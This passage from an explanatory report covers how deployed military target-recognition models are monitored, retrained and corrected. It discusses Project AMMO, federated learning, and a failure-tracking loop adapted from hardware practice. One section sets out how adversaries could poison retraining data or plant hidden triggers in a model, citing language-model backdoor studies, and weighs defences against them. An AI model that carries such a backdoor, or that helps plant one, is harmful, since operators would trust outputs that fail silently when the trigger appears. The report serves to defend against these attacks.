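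A patrol aircraft can collect too much data to send it all by radio. ITPro reports that one sortie by a British P-8 produces several terabytes. Sending three terabytes would take about three years over a 256-kilobit-per-second link and four weeks at 10 megabits per second. The Royal Air Force therefore stores and processes its P-8 data at the aircraft's home base, Lossiemouth in Scotland. Toby Milwright, a manager on that programme, told Technology Magazine (2025) that this was better than "breaking the networks", and that the people who collected the data are best placed to tag it. Processing at the home base is a useful compromise between processing on the aircraft and at a distant central site, because the analysts can ask the crew what happened.

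Navy helicopter squadrons used a similar approach at sea. In *The Dawn of Algorithmic Warfare*, Buck, a Navy lieutenant, describes how one of their training schools worked with Project Maven from July to November 2020 to save every byte that the MH-60R helicopter recorded. The data went onto a ruggedised, suitcase-sized storage device that holds 80 terabytes, enough for an air wing element's six-month deployment. Afterwards the Navy ships the device to a classified cloud, whereas sending 80 terabytes over the 256-kilobit link would take 79 years. However, a recording from the first week of a deployment reaches the developers about six months later, too late to correct the model for the crew that made it.

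Collecting all the data in one place does not make it usable either. MacAllister, Rupp and colleagues (2022), in *Developing a Scalable Data Analytics Pipeline for DoD AI/ML Applications*, studied test flights of the F-35 fighter, which produce data at six locations from more than forty aircraft with different hardware and software. They judged the recording a success but found that storage and access had become fragmented and that a lack of contextual information hampered analysis. For monitoring, that context would include the sensor settings, the crew's task, the model version and the threshold.

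### Radio silence, secrecy and suppliers

A radio transmission can reveal the sender's position to an enemy with direction-finding equipment. Sending the 38 seconds of statistics is therefore far less dangerous than sending five hours of clips, but a crew close to the enemy may send nothing. These missing reports bias the central record. Suppose ten ships each make the same number of detections, with a precision of 80% on eight of them and 50% on two in a contested strait. If those two send nothing, the central site calculates 80%, while the true figure for the fleet is 74%. Its display should mark the two ships as missing, because people could mistake a blank for "no alarm" on the ships most likely to have a problem.

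Classification rules can block a transfer even when the data link has enough capacity for it. Pierson describes mission imagery as scattered across classification levels, compartments and organisations, with slow procedures for moving it between networks. She thinks these restrictions do the most harm where identification has to be precise enough for targeting. Monitoring on the platform avoids having to move the imagery. Statistics may be easier to release than images, but a list of detections with times and places still shows where a drone was looking. Removing the places makes the list safer to release, but analysts can then no longer use it to see that the model is failing in a particular valley.

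Developers without clearance can't see the failures. Project Maven partly avoided this by placing staff beside the analysts. Military staff can also run the supplier's new version on 500 classified test images and send back only the scores. The supplier then learns, for example, that recall on missile launchers has dropped to 45%, but not that the missed launchers were all under trees. Somebody with access has to find that cause and reproduce the failure with images the developers are allowed to see.

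Suppliers of commercial language models have even less information about how their models perform in the field. A company that runs a public chatbot can study its logs and notice that users keep rephrasing a question. When the same model runs on a classified network with no connection to the supplier, the logs stay with the military. Unless the military shares information, the company won't know that the model is failing or even what people use it for. The military sees the failures but often can't change the model.

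Contracts can create the same barrier between organisations that all have clearance. If the Navy owns the images and a supplier owns the labels and the trained model, a second supplier may have to label the images and train a model again. The Navy also needs rights to the monitoring record, including each detection and its score, or it will lose its baseline when it changes suppliers.

### Project AMMO

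The most fully described American attempt to solve these problems is Project AMMO (Accelerated Machine Learning for Maritime Operations), which concerns automatic target recognition for underwater drones that look for mines. According to Verdict (2024), the Navy began it in 2022 with the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), the Pentagon office that brings in commercial technology, because the drones' recognition models were inaccurate and slow to adapt to enemy attacks and changing environments.

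Terrain was part of the problem. An object on sand looks different in sonar from the same object among rocks or debris, and DIU's Navy lead, Alex Campbell, told Bloomberg in 2024 that the bottom of the Red Sea does not look like the bottom off Hawaii. The old update procedure made the problem worse. Domino Data Lab, the San Francisco company that supplies the project's central platform, says in *Mean time to effect* (2026) that software updates were tied to vehicle maintenance, so a model that failed on a new seabed stayed in use until its drone was next serviced.

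DIU evaluated 30 commercial proposals and, in autumn 2022, signed contracts with five companies. The contracts had a combined ceiling of $7.5 million.

1. Models on the drone search the sonar data for suspicious shapes. Sailors review the resulting images.
2. Data from the mission go to a government cloud. Domino says it provides an environment at Impact Level 5, a Pentagon security level for sensitive but unclassified information, in which three contractor teams work without seeing each other's data.
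3. Monitoring software compares field data with the training data. Defense Innovation Unit's *Fiddler Labs — AMMO* describes a tool from Fiddler AI that detects drift in data such as images and helps engineers trace the cause. Fiddler AI's *U.S. Navy PMS 408 Reduces ML Model Update Time by 97%* gives the example of explaining why a model mistook planes in sonar images for ships.
4. Developers look for new kinds of target. Software from Arize AI groups similar images, which speeds up this search, according to Defense Innovation Unit's *Arize Ai — AMMO*. They then retrain the model.
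5. Latent AI's software compresses the model for the drone's processor. Defense Innovation Unit's *Latent AI — AMMO* speaks of "minimal accuracy loss" but gives no figure.
6. The drone receives the new model remotely when it surfaces, so nobody has to take it out of the water.

Weights & Biases is the fifth company. The design is mixed, with recognition running on the drone and drift detection and retraining happening ashore. Public descriptions do not cover how much sonar data comes back from each mission or who chooses it. If the Navy retrieves only the images that the model flagged, the monitoring data will not include the mines the model failed to detect.

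The project's first public success came in an exercise in the autumn of 2023. According to ExecutiveBiz, Commander Eli Ford of the Navy office that runs the programme said that participants collected sensor data, trained new models on a wider set of threats and returned the models to operators. Officials and suppliers have since given several figures for the speed of updates.

| Who makes the claim | What became faster | Before | After |
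|---|---|---|---|
| Major Nick Ksiazek of DIU, to Bloomberg (2024) | Deploying models to the drones | Six months | Less than a week |
| Fiddler AI | Updating a model | Not given | 97% less time |
| Domino, to Military Times (2026) | Updating models for new kinds of mine | Up to six months | Days |
| Domino (August 2026) | Retraining | 12 months | 6 days |
| Domino (August 2026) | Deployment | 6 months | 6 days |

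The figures are roughly consistent, since a 97% cut from six months leaves between five and six days. They all come from companies that sell the tools or from the office that chose them, and none of the accounts defines the starting point. The six days could begin at the first sign of a failure or when labelled images are ready. If retraining and deployment happen one after the other, the total is 12 days. The saving on deployment is the most believable, because sending a file to a surfaced drone takes less time than waiting for a maintenance visit.

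None of the accounts gives the models' recall or false-alarm rate before and after an update. Campbell said the technology had halved the time needed to search the sea floor for mines, and that missions took two fewer days and ten fewer sailors. Those savings are valuable, but missing a mine also shortens a mission, because nobody stops to examine it. In a field of 50 mines, a recall of 90% means missing five.

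AMMO's funding and scope have since grown. Axios' *Domino snags $16.5 million AI deal amid Pentagon software push* (2025) reported an award that extended the work beyond mines. In April 2026 the Navy gave Domino a further contract, which Military Times' *US Navy turns to AI firm Domino for options* (2026) described as worth up to $100 million and linked to clearing Iranian mines from the Strait of Hormuz. The official notice, Department of War's *Contracts for April 22, 2026* (2026), commits $16.6 million for one year. The total reaches $99.7 million only if the Navy takes up four further one-year options, to April 2031. The notice describes the purchase as machine-learning software and does not name AMMO.

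Thomas Robinson, Domino's chief operating officer, told Military Times that drones trained on Russian mines in the Baltic could be ready for Iranian ones in a week instead of a year. The case was hypothetical, and a Navy spokesman could not immediately comment. As of August 2026, Domino said the six-day cycle was working. No public source reports that the Navy used it to retrain a model for the strait, or how well such a model performed there.

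### Cameras on destroyers

The Navy is building a similar arrangement for surface ships. In February 2026, Navy Secretary John Phelan said the Data Edge Collection Kit (DECK) would let ships collect operational data and retrain models "on the fly", in FedTech's words (*WEST 2026*, 2026). The software company Applied Intuition announced the first DECK delivery in March, according to DefenseScoop (2026).

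By October the company was describing DECK more narrowly, saying it had collected thousands of hours of camera and sensor data for training but had not run production AI on the ships. The Vanguard USA's *Navy fields Applied Intuition AI on 5 Burke destroyers* reports this and a new contract for a system that will detect and track vessels around five destroyers. Breaking Defense puts the contract at $25 million. The destroyers are to send "useful clips" ashore when bandwidth and security allow, and receive new models at sea.

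The plan follows the third design closely, including its weak point. The company's account does not explain how the system decides that a clip is useful. If usefulness depends on what the detector noticed, the clips will not include a small boat it missed.

### Federated learning

Federated learning is a way to train a model without collecting the data in one place. Each platform trains its own copy on the examples it holds and sends back the changed model. A central server combines the copies and returns the result, and the cycle repeats. The usual method is a weighted average:

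w = Σ_k (n_k / n) w_k

Here w_k is the parameters from platform k, n_k is the number of examples that platform trained on, and n is the total. Phone keyboards can use the technique to learn from what people type without uploading the text. For the armed forces, it helps with both bandwidth and secrecy, but less than it first appears to.

Federated learning saves bandwidth when the updates are small or the stock of local data is very large. A 400-megabyte model that travels in both directions uses 800 megabytes per platform each round. Fifty rounds take more than 14 days over the 256-kilobit link, almost as long as sending the 20 hours of video. If the platforms change only 1% of the parameters and send only those, the 50 rounds take about three and a half hours.

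Secrecy is not guaranteed either, because an update can contain the image that produced it. Consider one unit in the first layer of a network, which computes z = w·x + b from an image x. If the platform trains on that single image, the gradients of the error L, which determine how training changes the parameters, are

∂L/∂w = δx and ∂L/∂b = δ

where δ measures how the error changes with z. Dividing the first by the second gives x, the exact image. Training on many images mixes them together and makes recovery harder, but a security officer has good reason to treat the update as being as secret as the pictures.

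Federated training is also harder when platforms operate in different conditions. A vehicle may be paler than grass but darker than snow. Suppose a simple model has one parameter, which measures how strongly paleness suggests a vehicle. A drone over grass learns +2 and a drone over snow learns −2. With equal numbers of examples, the average is 0, and the combined model ignores a clue that worked for both drones. A larger model trained on the pooled pictures could learn that the clue reverses on snow. Federated training can approach that result if the platforms exchange updates every few steps, but this uses more bandwidth.

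The platforms would also need correct labels on board, because training the model on its own detections would reinforce its mistakes. A drone's only labels are the ones its operator provides. If the server receives only parameters, no one at the central site can inspect the training examples, which makes tampering harder to notice.

There is little public evidence that militaries merge models trained on separate platforms. The published accounts of AMMO and the destroyer programme don't mention it, and describe developers ashore training on data that the platforms return. Civilian use on phones is weak support for military use, because phones have fast links and the user's next word immediately supplies the correct answer.

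A simpler version of the idea suits monitoring better. Platforms keep their images and send only counts of correct and incorrect detections, which take a few bytes. They should send counts instead of percentages. If one ship was right in 90 of 100 detections and another in 3 of 10, the average of the two percentages is 60%, but together they were right in 93 of 110, or 85%.

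## Can an adversary corrupt a model through the data used to retrain it?

Retraining is the main remedy for drift, and it often uses images from places where the enemy controls what appears in them. Data poisoning means corrupting a model with deliberately planted or mislabelled training data. The National Academies' committee expected models to improve with more operational data, but warned that poisoned data could cut performance significantly, especially if nobody noticed.

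The evidence comes from experiments on text models and public photographs, one small test with pictures of military vehicles, and US government guidance. The worked examples are invented.

### How an enemy can influence the data

An enemy can try to corrupt a model's training data by staging scenes, without hacking any computers. A decoy that fools the current model causes one wrong detection, but if its picture enters the training data with the wrong label, later versions can learn the mistake. The enemy has limited control over this, because it does not know whether a drone filmed the scene, whether the clip reached the developers, what label it received or when they will retrain the model.

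Deception can also corrupt the labels. Operators' honest mistakes are usually scattered, but an enemy can concentrate errors on one type of target. Suppose a training set of 20,000 images includes 500 of one type of missile launcher, and 400 of the set's labels are wrong. If the errors fall at random, about 10 of the launcher images are mislabeled. If the enemy disguises its launchers so well that all 400 errors fall on them, 80% of the launcher images train the model to classify launchers as trucks. In both cases, 98% of the labels in the full set are correct.

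An intruder or disloyal insider who reaches the data store has much more power, because they can alter images, change labels or delete examples. Nathaniel Bastian manages work on attacks against battlefield AI at DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency. He said in SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming* that the environment, the sensors, the data pipeline and the communication links are all vulnerable, while most attention has gone to the model.

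A model can be corrupted before the first field image arrives. *AutoDetect* (Liezenga, Wijnja et al., 2025), a study from the Dutch research organisation TNO, notes that military developers increasingly start from public datasets and ready-made models because building everything themselves is very slow or impossible. *AI Data Security* (2025), guidance that the US National Security Agency wrote with other American and allied agencies, estimates that gaining enough control of some public image collections to poison them can cost as little as $60.

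### General degradation and hidden triggers

The survey *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025) separates attacks that cause widespread errors from those that leave general performance intact. Developers have a good chance of noticing the first kind, because the new version of the model is less accurate on many kinds of image and so scores worse on ordinary tests.

A model with a backdoor, or hidden trigger, gives wrong answers when a certain pattern appears but otherwise works normally. Suppose a model is right on 9,000 of 10,000 test images but has a backdoor that makes it fail to detect any vehicle with a certain marking. If no test image shows the marking, the backdoor has no effect on the model's 90% score. If five do, it lowers the score by at most 0.05 percentage points. Operator corrections would also look normal until the enemy used the marking.

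Some attacks need no trigger. They cause the model to misclassify one chosen object and leave its other answers unchanged, which makes them hard to find by testing. Liezenga and colleagues point out that evaluation would expose a model that failed completely on a whole class, so a careful enemy has reason to prefer a narrower failure.

### How many planted examples are enough?

In October 2025, researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute challenged the assumption that larger training datasets make language models safer from poisoning. Researchers had previously measured the size of a poisoning attack as a share of the training data. This suggested that larger datasets were safer, because an attacker could not plausibly supply even 0.1% of a very large one.

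Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained 72 models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters, giving larger models proportionally more text. They mixed in 100, 250 or 500 documents designed to make the model produce gibberish after a certain phrase. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked at every model size with 250, although the largest models were trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter models, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

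A second experiment is closer to military retraining, which usually adapts an existing model. Souly and colleagues continued training a finished model on a mixture of clean and planted examples. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 had little effect on the attack, whose success depended mainly on the number of planted examples. The model still behaved normally when the trigger was absent.

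These results do not transfer directly to a tank detector. The researchers wrote the planted text and put it straight into the training set, while a staged scene has to pass through a camera, a selection rule and a human labeller. Anthropic describes the triggers as simple and the behaviours as low-stakes. Souly and colleagues also did not test whether the triggers survive the further training that commercial models normally receive.

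Results from image experiments are less consistent. In *CIS-BA* (2025), the trigger for a civilian object detector was an everyday arrangement of a person and an object. The attack became reliable once planted images exceeded about 0.9% of the training data, or about 180 images in a set of 20,000, and ordinary detection stayed stable.

Liezenga and colleagues ran the test closest to the military problem. They assembled MilCivVeh, a collection of pictures of military and civilian vehicles, and attacked a detector with visible patches. The attack worked only when the planted images made up a substantial part of the data, so they doubted it was practical. Their dataset was small and not very varied, and they say that judging the risk properly would require large, representative military datasets.

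| Experiment | What it took | Main difference from military retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues, training from scratch | 250 documents, at every model size | Text; the researchers controlled the planted documents completely |
| Souly and colleagues, adapting a finished model | Mainly a matter of number, not share | Text; no camera or labeller in between |
| *CIS-BA* | About 0.9% of the images | Civilian scenes; results from one test video |
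| Liezenga and colleagues | A substantial share of the images | Small dataset; researchers placed the patches and labels |

Neither experiment on detectors shows whether the number of planted images or their share of the training data matters. Until an experiment varies both, a unit would be unwise to assume that a large stock of clean images protects it. The NSA's guidance recommends adding clean data to "outnumber" the planted examples when there are few of them. That guidance appeared five months before the study by Souly and colleagues, whose results suggest that, at least for text, adding clean data helps much less than the guidance implies.

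### Why the most useful images are the easiest to plant

Developers need images that are unfamiliar to the model more than another 10,000 pictures of tanks it already recognises. These might show a new variant, a new kind of netting or a vehicle in snow. An enemy can produce such images at any time.

Suppose an enemy stages scenes that appear in 36 of the 7,200 clips from a drone's 20-hour flight, or 0.5%. If the drone sends developers 300 clips at random, one or two will probably show a staged scene. If it sends the 300 strangest clips and the staged scenes are strange enough, all 36 will be included and make up 12% of the sample. A selection rule that finds rare events efficiently therefore also helps an enemy get staged scenes into the sample.

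Rejecting unusual images does not solve the problem. Suppose a unit collects 20,000 images, of which 200 show a new enemy vehicle and 100 are planted. A filter picks out the 1,000 most unusual, including 180 of the new vehicle and 80 of the planted images. Deleting all 1,000 would remove 80% of the planted images, but also 90% of the images of the new vehicle, which the developers most wanted. The NSA's guidance recommends using anomaly detection to identify and remove suspicious data before training. This is sensible for much civilian data, but here it would discard too many useful images. Liezenga and colleagues make the same point about detecting patches, since military targets are so rare that looking for them already resembles looking for anomalies.

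Examples of past attacks can help to tell a new vehicle from a planted one. Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, observe that a set of clean images describes only what is normal, so a defence built on it must suspect everything else. They therefore start with a few images that an expert has confirmed as clean and a few that the expert has confirmed as planted. Software then compares every training image with these:

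score = Σ_j g_j exp(τ s_j) / Σ_j exp(τ s_j)

Here s_j is the similarity between the new image and confirmed image j, and g_j is 1 if that image was planted and 0 if it was clean. The constant τ sets how heavily the closest matches count. With τ at 5, an image whose similarity is 0.9 to one planted example and 0.5 to each of two clean ones scores 0.79, so it was probably planted too.

Han and colleagues used public photographs to test software that finds planted images from a few confirmed examples. In a collection of 50,000 images with 500 planted, it found at least 480 of them in every test of an attack without a trigger, while discarding less than 2% of the data and holding the attack's success rate to 5% or less. It also worked best against hidden triggers, as the only method that suppressed those attacks much more strongly discarded so much data that the model's accuracy fell below 50%.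 However, the confirmed examples came from the same attack as the images the software had to find, and a unit facing a new kind of attack would have no examples until an analyst recognised one.

### Checking the data before training

Provenance records log where each image came from and what happened to it afterwards. The NSA recommends a cryptographically signed ledger in which people can add entries but not change old ones. It also recommends a hash for each file, a short code that is computed from the file's contents and changes if anyone alters even one pixel. Whoever revises a label signs the revision, which becomes a separate entry. If the database fails its certificate check at the start of a training run, the NSA advises aborting the run and auditing everything.

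A military record would also need the aircraft, sensor, place, time, model version and labeller for each image. The aircraft should compute the hash, since a hash computed ashore cannot reveal changes made in transit. These measures do not expose a staged scene, because the file is an unaltered picture of a real decoy. But once analysts discover one planted image, they can use the record to find all the other images from the same valley, day or labeller.

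Quarantine means keeping new images out of the training set until somebody has cleared them. In the example above, a person could review the 1,000 unusual images in just under three hours, at ten seconds each, instead of deleting them. Liezenga and colleagues prefer detecting planted images to erasing them automatically, because the images show what the opponent is trying to do. Waiting also gives troops on the ground time to report that a column of tanks was made of plywood. However, quarantine delays the use of new data. If a programme retrains every six days but holds images for two weeks, every update will lack the most recent two weeks of images.

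Independent confirmation from another sensor or a ground report protects the labels even when a decoy deceives the analysts. For data collected from the web, the NSA suggests trusting an image and its caption only if the pair appears on many websites, since an attacker would then have to corrupt many of them. Similarly, a unit could accept a new vehicle type only after several aircraft had recorded it in several places. Reviewers should demand the most evidence when a new label would change how the model classifies something it already recognizes, such as when a known launcher is relabeled as a truck.

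The NSA also says that user feedback needs the same security as the original training data. When an operator marks an output "wrong", that feedback should therefore be signed and checked like any other change to the training set.

Removing near-copies is an additional safeguard that takes little effort. If the software keeps only one frame of each object per pass, an enemy needs 300 passes to plant 300 images, instead of ten seconds in front of a video camera.

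### What a random check can find

Suppose 100 of 20,000 images are planted. A random check of n images finds at least one with a probability of about

1 − (1 − 100/20,000)ⁿ

Checking 200 images gives a 63% chance of finding at least one planted image, and checking 600 gives a 95% chance. The larger check takes an hour and 40 minutes at ten seconds an image. Finding one planted image leaves the other 99 in the data, but it gives the developers reason to stop and search the provenance records.

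The formula holds only if checkers recognise every planted image they see. Han and colleagues cite an experiment in which 48 professional annotators inspected images from 16 kinds of attack and missed over 86% of the planted images that had subtle alterations and correct labels. If checkers recognise only 14% of planted images, the chance of finding at least one falls to about 13% when they check 200 images and 34% when they check 600. A 95% chance would require checking about 4,200 images, which would take nearly 12 hours.

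Altering an image this faintly usually requires access to the image file. Liezenga and colleagues consider faint noise unrealistic in a military setting because strict cybersecurity protects the data and the cameras. If that protection fails, an intruder could add noise that a person looking for odd markings will miss.

The number of images checked also has to grow with the dataset. For 100 planted images, a 95% chance of finding at least one requires checking about 3% of the data, which is 600 images out of 20,000 but 6,000 out of 200,000. If a fixed number of planted images is enough to corrupt a model, as a fixed number of planted samples was for text, collecting more data means more checking but doesn't require the enemy to plant more images.

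Software can direct the checkers to suspicious images. Liezenga and colleagues built AutoDetect, which compresses each part of an image and tries to reconstruct it. It reconstructs parts that look unlike ordinary scenery, such as a printed patch, poorly, so a large error is a warning. AutoDetect separated clean from poisoned images better than the existing methods they tried, and it does not need training pictures of military vehicles. But because it looks for patches, it is unlikely to detect a mislabelled launcher.

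### Testing the retrained model

A protected reference test set is a collection of images with well-confirmed labels that never enters the retraining data. Few people should be able to change it, and it should be stored apart from the field data so that one intruder cannot alter both. If the set contains 500 vehicles and recall falls from 80% to 70% after an update, the drop is unlikely to be due to chance, which would normally move the result by less than four points.

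Keeping a set of trusted images free of corruption matters more than making it large. Han and colleagues cite a study of five defences that rely on such sets, all of which failed when less than 1% of the trusted images were corrupted. For one of them, a single planted image among 100 made it worse than guessing. The set still needs recent images, but its maintainers should add one only after a source outside the image stream has confirmed it.

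Even a perfect reference set will not expose a hidden trigger that it does not contain. Comparing the new model with the previous one can help. Suppose both process 10,000 recent frames and disagree on 300. A person can review those in 50 minutes, and if 240 of them show vehicles with the same unusual marking, the developers have good reason to investigate that marking as a trigger. They should also run the previous model on the new training images. The images whose labels contradict its answers include any planted to change the model's answers, along with many that usefully correct its errors.

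Running the old and new versions of a model on the same images also helps distinguish poisoning from drift. If both do badly, conditions have probably changed. If only the new version does, the fault probably lies in the update, though it could be a simple training error rather than poisoning. This test is more informative than the NSA's rule of thumb that gradual changes are more likely to be drift and abrupt, dramatic ones more likely to be an attack. That rule is unreliable in war, because the first snowfall changes images abruptly and a patient enemy could poison a model gradually by adding 30 planted images to each of ten updates.

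The NSA also recommends using several distinct models that vote. Suppose developers divide 20,000 images by sector into five groups and train one model on each. If the planted images all come from one sector, they corrupt one model and the other four outvote it. An enemy who plants images in three of the groups could still win the vote. Each model also learns from only a fifth of the data, and a small drone may not have the computing power for five models. A central site could run the vote instead and treat disagreement among the models as an alarm.

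### Staged release and rollback

Staged release limits the damage from an update that passed the tests but should not have. A unit might install it on two aircraft out of twenty and let the old version run alongside, then expand to the rest after two weeks of similar results. This works well against general degradation but offers little protection from a hidden trigger, because the enemy can wait until all twenty aircraft have the update.

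Rollback means returning to an earlier version. Sending a model over a slow link can take hours, so each platform should keep the previous version and its threshold on board.

Going back one version may not be enough. Suppose planted images entered version 7 in March, but the developers didn't discover them until June, after releasing versions 8 and 9. If each version started from the one before, all three may contain the trigger. The developers have to return to version 6, remove the planted images and repeat the later training with the remaining data. Souly and colleagues found that further training on clean text weakened a trigger, but slowly and at a rate that depended on how they had planted it, so adding clean data to version 9 might not remove the trigger. Rollback also brings back any drift the updates had fixed. A commander may therefore have to choose between a model that fails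 to detect tanks in snow and one that may ignore a tank marked with the trigger.

### Has this happened to a military system?

Public sources do not document a case in which an enemy corrupted a fielded military model through its retraining data. DARPA's *SABER* programme page describes data poisoning and related attacks as "theoretical", says that nobody has practically demonstrated them in operational settings, and concludes that the risks to battlefield AI remain largely unknown. The lack of documented cases is only mildly reassuring, because a hidden trigger is designed to escape notice and an armed force that found one would have good reasons not to disclose it.

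DARPA's SABER programme (Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness) is meant to reduce this uncertainty. *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (DARPA, 2025) explains that most earlier demonstrations took place in laboratories, where researchers had full control of the data and access to the model. The 24-month programme is to build a red team, a group that plays the enemy, and have it attack AI-enabled vehicles and drones in realistic exercises. According to SIGNAL Media, it starts with four months of planning, followed by nine months of tests on ground vehicles and then similar tests on drones.

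In DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025), a prospective bidder asked whether the defending team would retrain on data that the red team had poisoned. DARPA did not guarantee this but replied that "we will test poisoned data pipelines". It added that attackers could poison data by physical means or electronic warfare as well as by hacking, and that the teams would experiment with different levels of access to the defenders' systems, which should help to show how much an enemy could achieve from outside.

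Each exercise lasts at least seven days. A full cycle of planting, collecting, labelling, retraining and release would only just fit into a week, even at the six-day pace claimed for the Navy's mine-hunting drones. The results will therefore be more informative about quick attacks than about an enemy who plants a few images a month for a year.

*BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (Military & Aerospace Electronics, February 2026) reported a $3.9 million SABER contract for BAE Systems. However, DARPA says SABER is interested in assessing vulnerabilities and "not interested in defense", although the red team will share its findings with the defenders. The programmes that own the models are responsible for building the defences, and US guidance leaves them much discretion. *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025), the notice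 that the US cybersecurity agency CISA issued with the NSA's document, only encourages defence companies and owners of national security systems to review that document.

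## How does a detected failure become a verified correction?

A retrained model can pass its tests and still have the fault that prompted the retraining. Reliability engineers guard against this problem in hardware with a failure reporting, analysis and corrective action system (FRACAS), which tracks a failure from the first report until engineers have corrected the cause and shown that the correction works. FRACAS needs some changes for learned models, because they do not wear out or break as machine parts do.

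The evidence comes from military handbooks, draft legislation, and advice from companies and consultants. None of these sources documents a fielded military model going through the whole procedure. The numbers in the worked example are invented.

### The loop for a broken camera

The military handbook MIL-HDBK-2155 defines FRACAS. EverySpec's catalogue entry, *MIL-HDBK-2155, Military Handbook* (1995), gives the handbook's purpose as using failure and maintenance data promptly to stop failures from recurring. Intertek Inform's *Failure Reporting, Analysis and Corrective Action Taken* (2019) lists the handbook as current, with a notice revalidating it in July 2019. Reliability Analysis Center's *A Primer for DoD Reliability, Maintainability, Safety and Logistics Standards* (1992) explains each step of the Navy standard that the handbook replaced.

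Suppose a drone's infrared camera goes black after an hour in cold air.

1. Report the failure. The Department of Defense's *DoD Handbook- Failure Reporting Analysis and Corrective Action Taken* (1995) requires the identity of the failed item, the symptoms, the test conditions, any built-in-test result and the operating time. The crew therefore records the camera's serial number, the black picture, the temperature, the "no video signal" message and 412 hours of use.
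2. Verify the failure. Technicians put the camera in a cold chamber, and it goes black again. They trace the fault to a smaller part, such as a circuit board, and verify it again at that level.
3. Analyse it. An X-ray shows a cracked solder joint that opens in the cold. A search of old reports finds the same crack in three other cameras.
4. Correct the cause. The manufacturer changes the solder.
5. Verify the correction. Engineers fit the new joint to a few cameras and repeat the cold test before changing the production line.
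6. Close the report. It stays on file, and engineers reopen it if the failure returns.

According to the Reliability Analysis Center, closing a failure report means that engineers have found a sound correction and planned how to introduce it. They may also close a report without a correction if their managers agree that the investigation was thorough. A closed report therefore doesn't prove that the failure has been fixed. For a learned model, it is safer to keep the report open until the correction has passed a test on new data.

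The findings must also reach the engineers and managers who make decisions. That link was reportedly missing before the strike on the school in Minab, because an analyst's note on the building's new use never reached the targeting database.

### Why one wrong output is not a defect

Unlike a camera that goes black, a model that misses one vehicle in 250 may be working exactly as it did when the military accepted it. Engineers therefore have to group the model's errors by condition and look for groups with more errors than expected.

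Suppose a unit has records of 2,400 encounters. An encounter is one vehicle passing once through the camera's view, confirmed by a source other than the model. A miss is an encounter in which the model never flagged the vehicle.

| Ground | Encounters | Missed | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare | 2,000 | 8 | 0.4% |
| Snow | 400 | 12 | 3.0% |
| All | 2,400 | 20 | 0.8% |

At the miss rate for bare ground, 400 encounters would produce one or two misses, so the 12 under snow are far more than chance would explain. The overall miss rate is still acceptable if the unit allows up to 1%. These 12 misses are the failure that goes into the loop.

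Searching through many groups can also produce false leads. Suppose a model misses 2% of vehicles in every one of 20 sectors, with 100 encounters per sector. By luck alone, the worst sector will probably show five or more misses. The next 100 encounters there will produce about two on average, so even a correction that does nothing will seem to have cut the misses by more than half. Before spending effort on a suspicious group, a unit should confirm the problem on new encounters or have a physical reason to expect it, as it does with snow.

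### What the failure record has to contain

PPI's *Failure Analysis and Corrective Action Report* lists fields for recording hardware failures, including the part number, serial number, manufacturer and total operating time. Most of these are of little use for a model failure. If twenty drones carry the same model version, all twenty will make the same mistake on the same image, so the serial number hardly matters and replacing the model with another copy won't correct the mistake.

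| Hardware report | Equivalent for a model | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Part and serial number | Exact model version, including the compressed copy on the platform | The compressed copy may behave differently from the original |
| Operating time | Time, place, weather and sensor settings | A model does not age, but its surroundings change |
| Symptoms | The input image, the model's output and its score | Engineers can repeat the failure |
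| Test conditions | Preprocessing, threshold and the crew's task | Each can cause a miss without any fault in the model |
| Built-in-test result | Any out-of-distribution flag | No self-test shows that an answer is wrong |
| The failed part, tagged and stored | The original recording and a copy of the model version | Overwriting either one destroys the evidence |

Preprocessing is what software does to an image before the model receives it, such as shrinking it or stretching its contrast. If the software shrinks a picture from 4,000 pixels wide to 1,000, a tank 23 pixels long becomes about 6 pixels long. An engineer who tests the model on the full-size picture may find the tank easily and wrongly conclude that the crew made a mistake.

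If the record is complete, a model's failure is easier to verify than a camera's. An engineer runs the same version of the model on the same image with the same settings, which takes seconds and should give the same output. If the output differs, the record is incomplete or the software on the drone differs from the copy ashore.

### Finding the cause of the misses under snow

The cause may be the training data, the labels, the sensor or the way the crew used the model. The team reruns all 12 misses, gets the same result each time, and then looks for what the misses have in common.

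Two of the twelve failures come from a single aircraft, and its recordings show ice on the lens. One comes from a crew that flew above the approved altitude to clear a ridge, which made the vehicle too small in the image. The other nine come from several aircraft and show vehicles with snow on their roofs. The training set contains 300 pictures of vehicles in snow, but in 90 of them the labellers had drawn no box around the snow-covered vehicles, so the model learned to treat such vehicles as ground.

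The twelve misses under snow have three causes: incorrect labels, ice, and altitude. If the team retrains on corrected labels but doesn't address the ice and altitude, the miss rate under snow may fall no lower than 3 in 400, or 0.75%.

### Choosing a correction

Some corrections take minutes and others take weeks, so a unit may use several in turn.

A restriction on use, such as an order not to rely on the model over snow, takes effect immediately but leaves crews without the model's help in those conditions.

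Lowering the threshold can recover vehicles that the model scored just below it. Suppose four of the nine snow-covered vehicles scored between 0.35 and 0.5, and the others scored close to zero. Lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.35 would recover the four, but could raise false alarms on a flight from 20 to 70. The other five would need another remedy.

Rollback helps if the latest update caused the misses. To find out, the team has to run the previous version on all 400 encounters, not only on the 12 failures. Testing only on the failures always favours any alternative, because the current version missed all of them. Suppose the previous version detects 8 of those 12 vehicles but misses 20 in the other 388 encounters. It then has 24 misses in total, against 12 for the current version.

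Here, only retraining on corrected labels and new pictures of snow removes the main cause. The ice requires a lens heater, and the altitude problem requires either instructing the crew or training on pictures taken from higher up.

### How many encounters without a miss are enough?

The team first runs the retrained model on the nine images that exposed the label problem. It should now detect the vehicles, but success proves little if those images were in its training data. The team therefore also needs to test the model on new encounters under snow.

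Suppose the team wants to claim, with 95% confidence, that the miss rate is now below 1%. If the true rate were p, the chance of n independent encounters without a miss would be (1 − p)ⁿ. The team needs enough encounters to push that chance down to 5% when p is 1%:

n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − 0.01) ≈ 298.1

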